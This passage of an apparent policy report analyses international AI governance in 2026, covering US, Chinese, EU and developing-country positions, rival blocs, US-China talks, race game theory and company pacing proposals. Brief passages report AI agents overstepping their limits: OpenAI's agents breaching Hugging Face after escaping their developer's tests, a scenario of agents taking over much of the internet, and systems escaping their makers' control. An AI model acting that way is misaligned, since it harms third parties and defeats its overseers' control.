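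#### What the administration accepts

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science office, to the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings reports that she spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty.

American domestic policy is also mostly voluntary. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or advance approval. An international agreement that required tests before release would therefore place stricter requirements on American companies than their own government does.

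Trump softened his tone in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if he meant guardrails that the United States chooses for itself or agrees with China. Neither suggests that he would accept rules made at the UN.

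#### Pax Silica

The United States has formed its own group, Pax Silica, around the AI supply chain. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing semiconductors, rare earths and other things the industry needs.

Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of what Brookings describes as a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

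The first practical project is a digital platform that would certify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs. It would start in Panama's ports and extend to other members if it worked. The State Department expected to fund three agreements of 1 to 50 million dollars each, or at most 150 million dollars in total.

Pax Silica matters to the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue because it gives governments another reason to stay close to the United States. It contains no AI safety rules and does not compete with their work. Several participants in a closed discussion that Brookings helped to run in July doubted that it had much to offer, since it had no public plan. They also said that many members wanted reassurance about their access to American models. Allies had learned in June that this access was not guaranteed, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic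 to disable two models.

### China

China supports a leading role for the UN in AI governance and has also founded its own organisation. After the vote in February, its delegate called capacity-building a "core issue" for the Panel and asked the experts to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) says the official reasons for the organisation are to practise multilateralism and to answer developing countries' call to narrow the digital divide.

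Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Global Dialogue ended in Geneva. Guterres attended the signing. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, which makes it separate from the UN, but says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

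WAICO's main functions, according to the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, are to:

- harmonise technical standards
- make AI systems from different suppliers work together
- support open-source AI

WAICO's wider aims include expanding access to AI and promoting safe and ethical systems. None of its functions would let it inspect a developer or stop the release of a model.

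The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African countries. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. This brought the number of signatories to at least 34.

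No Western country was among the founders. Speakers in the Brookings discussion also noted the small number of African members. The ten that joined make up about a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's 54 states. The speakers saw the launch as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and some thought that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. This is true so far, because universities can already download the models, while the organisation has not yet produced a standard or a training programme.

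#### Does WAICO weaken the UN?

China presents its organisation as complementary to the UN, but Brookings sees an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure". The agreement's references to the UN Charter do not show which view is right, because an organisation can respect the Charter and still take work away from UN agencies.

Conflict is most likely over standards. If WAICO brings its members' proposals to ITU and the international standards bodies, it could give developing countries more influence there. If its members adopt separate standards, companies will face the incompatible rules that the Advisory Body warned about, and a country that buys Chinese systems may find it harder to switch to other systems.

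The two groups differ in form as well as in purpose:

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | International agreement that creates an organisation |
| Started | December 2025 | Proposed in July 2025, signed in July 2026 |
| Size | 24 signatories in June 2026 | At least 34 signatories by the end of July 2026 |
| Main work | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and infrastructure | Standards, access to AI and open-source software |
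| Open question | What members receive in return | Which commitments members make |

Brookings's participants feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps. Their membership does not yet show such a split. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It had also offered a national centre to the UN's capacity-building network.

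### The European Union

The EU mainly demands scientific evidence that no government controls. When the Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue, Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, said its priorities had always been an independent Panel and a Dialogue open to people outside government. He also said the agreement sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant. In February 2026, Cyprus, speaking for the EU, called the Panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy". Canada, Australia, the Republic of Korea and several other countries supported that statement.

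The United Kingdom took a similar position but asked more specifically that the Panel's members agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and that they publish these procedures. This is the more useful request because outsiders can check whether the Panel has met it.

In Geneva, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's senior official for digital policy, repeated the call for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their rules to attract companies. The EU's alternative is its AI Act, which places stricter duties on riskier uses and applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. It therefore affects developers in California and Hangzhou without any agreement at the UN. Governments elsewhere can also copy parts of it.

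The EU has made this model less persuasive by postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although rules on transparency took effect on 2 August 2026. The postponed duties have not been repealed, and companies may need the time. But a government considering a similar law can now ask why it should impose duties that European companies do not yet have to meet.

European governments have also been cautious about what the UN should pay for. They supported the Panel and the Dialogue but resisted stronger commitments on capacity-building during the WSIS review. Both the EU and the Netherlands have joined the American group, Pax Silica. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

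### The developing countries

#### What the Group of 77 wants

The Group of 77 accepted resolution 79/325 as a compromise. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group, said that the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but that nobody should mistake this for a retreat from its priorities. The priorities he named were "robust capacity-building" and the full inclusion of developing countries in decisions about AI. He also stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency.

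The group argues that AI will help public services, health and education in poorer countries only if those countries have fair access to it and a part in writing the rules. In February 2026, Uruguay's delegate renewed the group's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee this inclusion. She regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on the Panel.

The group has had the most success with representation. All its members may attend the Dialogue, and the Panel's seats are spread across the world's regions. It has had much less with technology and finance, where it needs other governments or companies to give something up. The UN fund for AI remains a proposal, and the group did not get the commitments on technology transfer that it sought in the WSIS review.

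Some developing countries seek these things outside the UN's negotiations. On 2 July 2026 President Paul Kagame of Rwanda helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives under ITU. Nigeria, Namibia and Togo take part, as do senior executives of Amazon and Microsoft. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. A president can ask a chief executive there directly for investment, which is not possible in a general debate in New York, but a small country has little to bargain with.

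#### Where they differ

The Group of 77's common statements cover very different interests. Paraguay belongs to the group but joined the United States in voting against the Panel's members, and Tunisia, which also belongs, abstained. Both were free to do so despite Uruguay's statement for the group and the support of most members, because the group coordinates positions but cannot tell delegations how to vote.

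Members have also chosen different partners. Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan are founders of WAICO, while Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined the American group, Pax Silica. Two of the countries that joined Pax Silica have also helped lead the UN's work on AI. Costa Rica led the negotiations on resolution 79/325 with Spain before joining, and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue ten days after her country joined.

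For most of these countries, joining more than one group is a sensible precaution. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were too expensive or hard to get, or were combining the two. A government in the same position gains little by promising to rely on one supplier. Governments will find it harder to avoid choosing if the United States makes access to its chips conditional on staying away from Chinese systems, or if WAICO's standards exclude American systems.

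The members also disagree about what the rules should contain. In Geneva, Uruguay based its own position on human rights law, while the group's statement left human rights out. Countries with their own AI industries, such as Brazil and India, can expect to gain from open markets and shared standards in ways that a country without reliable electricity cannot. Capacity-building unites the group because members can all ask for it without accepting limits on what they do with AI.

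### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held official talks on AI only once before 2026. They recognised the need for such talks in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the most important result of that period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

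After the Geneva meeting, the official dialogue lapsed for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the lapse remarkable given the speed of AI development and the growing number of incidents with advanced systems. Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued for practical cooperation alongside competition.

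#### May and September 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two governments would hold one, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The American government had issued no similar statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, published its analysis of the summit, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

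China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI after Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh point in the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) establishes the dialogue to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents.

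The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but China's list uses "AI". This small difference in wording shows that the two governments were describing the same agreement to different audiences.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. The channel would be most useful in the first hours, when Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American state. But if each government decides for itself what counts as serious, the Americans could stay silent until they knew more, and by then the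 misunderstanding would already have occurred.

Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, although the summit had brought no major breakthrough.

#### November 2026

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's version of the same Reuters story specifies that the models would be tested before release. It adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

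After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second statement is much narrower, because it would allow an army to send out drones that choose their own targets as long as a person had ordered the operation.

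Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding still covers a subject outside the remit of the UN's new bodies.

The United States and China continued to compete. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction between the restrictions and the meeting, and said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

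### Can the UN make progress without them?

The vote on the Panel shows that the UN can create institutions over American opposition. China's support helped, but the United States could not have stopped the members' appointment even with several more votes. The members published a report within five months and presented it at the Global Dialogue. The two Americans on the Panel serve in a personal capacity and did not need their government's approval.

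The United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If the other 191 UN members agreed on tests for advanced models, the agreement would cover few of the companies that build them. The EU can impose obligations on foreign developers because its market is large, but few developing countries have a market that companies would be unwilling to lose.

The United States gains further influence from the Dialogue's search for common understandings, because it can block or weaken a text if governments decide by consensus. If they vote instead, the result may be as close as the committee vote on Russia's resolution in November 2026, and a text with that much opposition would be a poor basis for asking companies to change what they do.

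Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. They also thought the UN needed specific cooperation between the two powers, and the incident channel is a first step towards it. If the two governments agree on a definition of a serious incident, other countries could later use it too, for example to share incidents at the Dialogue, as the Advisory Body suggested.

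Such a sequence has a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and by 1968 had agreed on a draft treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly endorsed before other states signed it. The hotline did not cause the treaty. The two governments had a strong shared interest in keeping the weapons from others, and many developing countries would fear that an agreement on advanced AI was likewise meant to keep the technology from them.

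It is also uncertain whether China and the United States would bring their results to the UN. On 19 November they and Russia promised to reform the UN to make it respond better to "global challenges" and conform to its "fundamental mission of international peace and security". Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the text of that promise, does not mention AI. American officials can read it as support for their view that the Panel and the Dialogue are outside the UN's proper work, and Chinese officials can reply that AI is a global challenge.

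The bilateral talks also depend heavily on the two countries' leaders. They stopped after one meeting in 2024 and resumed only when Trump and Xi wanted them to. By contrast, the Panel's members have a mandate until February 2029, whoever governs in Washington or Beijing.

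## Does advanced AI need rules agreed between states?

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The case for such a framework is good where one country's AI could do serious harm in other countries, and where each government hesitates to regulate because it fears falling behind. The case is much weaker for everyday uses of AI, which national law can usually handle.

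### What Guterres asked for

Guterres wanted the AI risk management framework to be "globally inclusive and principles-based", with independent oversight, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The same day, he made the smaller request that governments "begin discussions", which they could do within weeks. The framework would be due in November 2027, almost eleven months after he leaves office and early in the General Assembly session that will review the Compact.

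allAfrica lists six elements of the framework, and most of them go well beyond Objective 5:

| Element of the framework | Nearest commitment in Objective 5 |
|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | A general promise to promote safe AI |
| Common approaches to testing | None |
| Clear safeguards and standards | A call on standards bodies to cooperate |
| Basic transparency requirements | A general aim of promoting transparency |
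| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | The Scientific Panel, which does not test models |
| Help for every country to apply the measures | Training, partnerships and a request for financing options |

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for advanced AI and common methods "to evaluate and verify risks". He also wanted companies to answer for their systems, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had already asked for baselines in Geneva in July, but the deadline was new.

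He left governments a good deal of freedom. National approaches could differ as long as countries used comparable evaluations and common terms and learned from each other's serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). A "framework" could also be non-binding, like the Compact. The Global Dialogue was never intended to produce a treaty, as GDN Online noted in July, so governments that wanted one would have to negotiate it separately.

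#### The Bridgetown Call to Action

More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended the summit, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. They issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In it, Xinhua reports, they urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. That request would fit within Objective 5. Prime Minister Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep advanced models under human control.

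Other leaders had already asked for such an initiative. In September, twenty-two of them, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted testing before release to be mandatory and reports of serious incidents to be shared. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa signed, but those of the United States and China did not. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the Barbados summit had heeded this call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

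Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include both the United States and China, to reach a deal on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Chatham House supports the attempt in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) but thinks it needs both powers to join.

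Political interest in AI has grown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. But leaders who are worried about AI may still oppose international rules on it.

### Harm that crosses borders

The simplest argument for rules between states is that a government cannot regulate a developer in another country whose AI harms its people. In an interview in Barbados, Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale.

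A kill switch would help if a ministry's own AI system began to malfunction, but it would not stop an agent attacking the bank from a server in another country, because Barbados would not have bought that agent.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 shows that the danger is real, although the damage was small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He gives no probability for this, and his company sells AI. But even if his timetable is wrong, such an attack would not stay in one country.

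Many other cross-border harms need no new rules for developers. Burnham told a parliamentary committee of signs that attackers had used AI against Britain's work and pensions ministry in November (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). If criminals used an ordinary AI tool, police can pursue them under existing cybercrime agreements. But those agreements cover people who commit crimes and contain little about how carefully a company must test a model before releasing it.

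### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it and nobody can be excluded, whether or not they helped to pay. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, a group of scientists called on governments to recognise AI safety as a "global public good", in a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. But each country has a reason to provide too little of such a good.

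Suppose a safety rule costs a country 10 billion dollars and prevents 30 billion dollars of expected damage, spread evenly over ten countries. The country pays 10 billion but avoids only 3 billion of damage to itself, so it does not adopt the rule. If all ten countries adopted the rule, each would pay 10 billion and avoid 30 billion of damage. An agreement makes all of them better off if they keep it.

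The argument is weaker for some kinds of safety work. A large country may suffer enough of the damage to justify adopting the rule for its own benefit alone. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models reliable. Once one government has paid for a good testing method and published it, others can use it cheaply. Guterres was thinking of such sharing when he said that if countries agree on tests and responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

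Restraint is harder to supply than research. A few rich countries could fund research by themselves, but if one developer releases a dangerous system, the caution of all the others may not help. The public-good argument therefore supports an agreement on limits more strongly than one on research.

### The race as a game

A race gives governments a further reason to be less careful than they would like. Game theorists can show this with two states, A and B, that each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for A, with higher numbers being better. The same numbers apply to B with the roles swapped.

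| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff, case 1 | A's payoff, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Restrain | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain | Race | 1 | 1 |

In case 1, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

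Case 2 changes two payoffs, making mutual restraint worth 4 and racing alone worth 3. A now prefers restraint if it expects B to restrain itself, but still does better by racing if it expects B to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the states reach depends on whether they trust each other.

Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If falling behind were worse, with a payoff of 0 instead of 1, *p* would have to be above two thirds. Governments that fear falling behind therefore need more assurance before they hold back.

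An agreement can help in both cases. In case 2 it mainly has to let each side see what the other is doing. In case 1 it has to remove the incentive to cheat, for example through a penalty of more than 1 point for a side that races alone. Whether anyone could check and enforce such an agreement is a separate problem.

Repetition can also make restraint stable in case 1. If both states threaten to race permanently after any cheating, a cheater gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. Cheating then brings no net gain if a state values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if states notice the cheating and no single round settles the contest.

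#### Which case fits AI?

The two cases differ mainly in how attractive winning is. Suppose a lone racer in case 1 gets 4 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control. If the chance of losing control is above one in four, racing alone is worth less than 3 on average, so mutual restraint becomes the better outcome for both and the game turns into case 2.

Nobody knows that probability, but there is reason to doubt that a winner would be safe. According to The Straits Times, Britain's AI Security Institute said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

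In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, resembles case 2. In their view, a system powerful enough to justify racing would also be powerful enough to provoke a war between great powers or escape its makers' control. This argument is strong against someone who believes superintelligence is possible and wants to build it first. It is weaker against a government that expects AI to bring ordinary economic and military advantages, which a country can enjoy without much risk of losing control of the AI.

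*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states could have less to gain from racing alone, even without an agreement. Each would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that came close to dominance, at first with cyberattacks and in the worst case with strikes on data centres. But a state that misjudged a rival's project might attack without good reason, so deterrence would work better if governments agreed on what counts as a dangerous project.

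The American government has mostly behaved as if it were in case 1, imposing chip controls and showing reluctance to accept guardrails. Its incident channel with China suggests that both governments also see a shared danger. Both views can be right, because states share an interest in keeping AI under human control even though each wants more AI for its own economy and army than its rival has. An agreement limited to the risk of losing control is therefore more plausible than one that slows AI as a whole.

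### What the companies propose

The companies building advanced AI also describe themselves as caught in a race. In September, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and proposed slowing the rate at which AI improves. He set out three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuous access to their work, much as an employee would have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
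3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The second step needs governments even within one country, because competition law can forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop their products.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI building its own more capable successors), and pacing of the most advanced models. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep the controls on chip exports to China. So he treats losing control of AI as a shared problem, but still wants democracies to win the competition between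 states.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

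A limit on AI models needs a measure that rivals accept. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, who holds that post, has suggested perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. Its advantage is that it is a single number. But two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they do with software tools, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous model.

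Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Delays this short gain little time if other companies don't slow down. Anthropic also gives up little by waiting, so the delays are weak evidence that it would accept a limit that threatened its lead.

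The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the safety practices of a leading company. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster by staying in front, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes that leading the field speeds it up.

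Even so, companies have made more voluntary promises. In September, American technology executives accepted a voluntary safety code at the White House. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for developing AI responsibly (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). But some executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, want to continue at full speed, according to The Express Tribune. If one large developer refuses to take part, the others face case 1 again, and only a government can require that developer to join them.

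### The case against international rules

#### National law and liability are enough

Most advanced AI comes from companies in two countries, so two national laws could cover most of it without a treaty. Courts could also give developers a reason to be careful by making them pay for the damage they cause. In July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published plans for regulation that relied on independent testing and an American-led body, although they disagreed about Washington's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

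Waiting for an international agreement may delay national law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain intends to seek common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces its own AI legislation, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home. If the G20 fails to agree, Britain will have delayed its own legislation by a year without gaining common safeguards.

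Liability works poorly for the largest harms. If an AI agent causes $300 billion of damage and its developer has only $100 billion, the developer can pay only a third, so it has too little legal incentive to prevent the rest. A Barbadian bank harmed by the agent would also have to collect its money from a company in California. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but think regulation is also needed.

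National regulation is a more serious alternative. Its weakness is that the United States and China may each refuse to regulate strictly for fear of falling behind the other, as in the race game. Whether they would is uncertain, though the American government has so far kept its testing scheme voluntary. This risk justifies an agreement between the countries that can build advanced AI, but it does not show that all 193 UN members have to negotiate one.

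#### Rules made now would address the wrong risks

Treaties are hard to change, and experts may be wrong about which dangers matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of accident and attack than restrict who may build powerful AI.

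Amodei makes part of the same argument about the pause that some people proposed in 2023. He thinks it made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Strict rules adopted that year might well have regulated chatbots and missed agents. He believes researchers can learn enough from current models for an extra year or two of work to greatly reduce the risk.

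The Hugging Face breach counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about speed, because the agents escaped from their developer's own tests and nobody had to adopt them first. But the breach supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience, since ordinary cybersecurity might have stopped it.

The best reply to the concern that forecasts may be wrong is to write rules that can change. Under the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, governments can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could likewise require testing and incident reporting, and let a technical committee update the tests. This would reduce the damage from a mistaken forecast, though governments would still have to act before the evidence was complete. How much evidence they should demand before restricting AI depends on values as well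 as on how fast it becomes dangerous, since some people think it worse to restrict something harmless and others to permit something harmful.

#### The lost benefits would outweigh the dangers

If AI speeds up medical research, patients who would otherwise have lived will die during any slowdown. Amodei, who himself wants a slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

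The case for delaying advanced AI depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose faster progress would save a million lives a year, and a year's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. Counting expected lives alone, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered that chance by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who expects a reduction of a full percentage point should therefore strongly favour waiting, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary should oppose any delay.

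Supporters of limits reply that hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, and that companies could keep improving them, though more slowly. That would preserve some of AI's benefits but not all of them, because the hardest research may need the most capable systems.

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement about probabilities, but it would not settle three questions of values: how to weigh the nearly certain loss of some patients now against a small chance of losing far more people later, whether future generations should count equally, and who may decide to take the risk. The third question arises because a disaster would also kill people in countries that had no part in building the system.

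#### A treaty would protect the leading companies

Large companies can afford testing and reporting more easily than small ones. An evaluation that costs 20 million dollars is 0.2 per cent of a 10-billion-dollar research budget but 20 per cent of a 100-million-dollar one. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to letting the leading companies choose the rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the sensible response to Amodei's warnings is to stop entrusting him with so much power.

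Governments can write the rules so that they largely avoid holding back countries and companies that are behind. If the duties begin only at a very high level of capability, most small developers will never meet them. A cap on capability would also affect the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up. Export controls and expensive licences, however, fall mainly on countries and companies that are behind. Pakistan's warning about "gatekeeping" is therefore a better objection to those measures than to a cap that applies equally to everyone.

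Karpf's objection also supports public regulation over self-regulation. Companies have the technical knowledge, but they do not need to make the final decision. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development and release of advanced AI can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and audit, so governments would depend less on what companies say about themselves.

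A deeper fear is that strong rules would concentrate power in governments. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI to a few actors would reduce competition and create single points of failure. A government that can approve or reject every advanced model could also favour models that help it watch its citizens. Guterres fears the opposite. He told the Barbados summit that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and he thought the UN and other post-war institutions were poorly equipped for this shift.

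Some of this dispute is factual, since researchers can study whether past safety rules reduced competition. The rest is about whom people would rather trust with a powerful technology. A citizen of a country with independent courts and a free press has more reason to trust public regulation than someone whose government jails its critics does, and the same international rules would apply to both.

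## Is there an international regime for AI, and should the United Nations lead it?

Governments have no international regime for AI in the usual sense. They have many overlapping institutions, none of which can overrule the others, and no worldwide rules for advanced AI. The UN is well placed to connect these institutions, but rules for advanced AI would probably have to start in a smaller group that includes the United States and China.

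### What counts as a regime

The standard definition comes from the American political scientist Stephen Krasner. For Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, a regime consists of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which expectations converge in one area of international relations. Expectations converge when each government knows roughly how the others will behave and plans accordingly. World trade has all four parts, while AI has only some of them:

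| Part | Meaning | Example from world trade | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Beliefs about facts, causes and what is right | Freer trade makes countries richer | Some shared beliefs |
| Norms | General rights and duties | Treat all trading partners alike | A few, mostly weak |
| Rules | Specific requirements and bans | A maximum tariff on steel | None worldwide |
| Decision-making procedures | Usual ways of making and carrying out joint decisions | Rounds of negotiation | For evidence and discussion only |

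A regime has to outlast the bargain that produced it. In the Korean War, both sides spared certain sanctuaries from bombing. Krasner cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who did not count this as a regime because each side held back only while it suited its short-term interests. By the same standard, the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is so far just an agreement. It could become part of a regime if both governments kept using it even when staying silent would better serve their short-term interests.

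### Which parts exist for AI?

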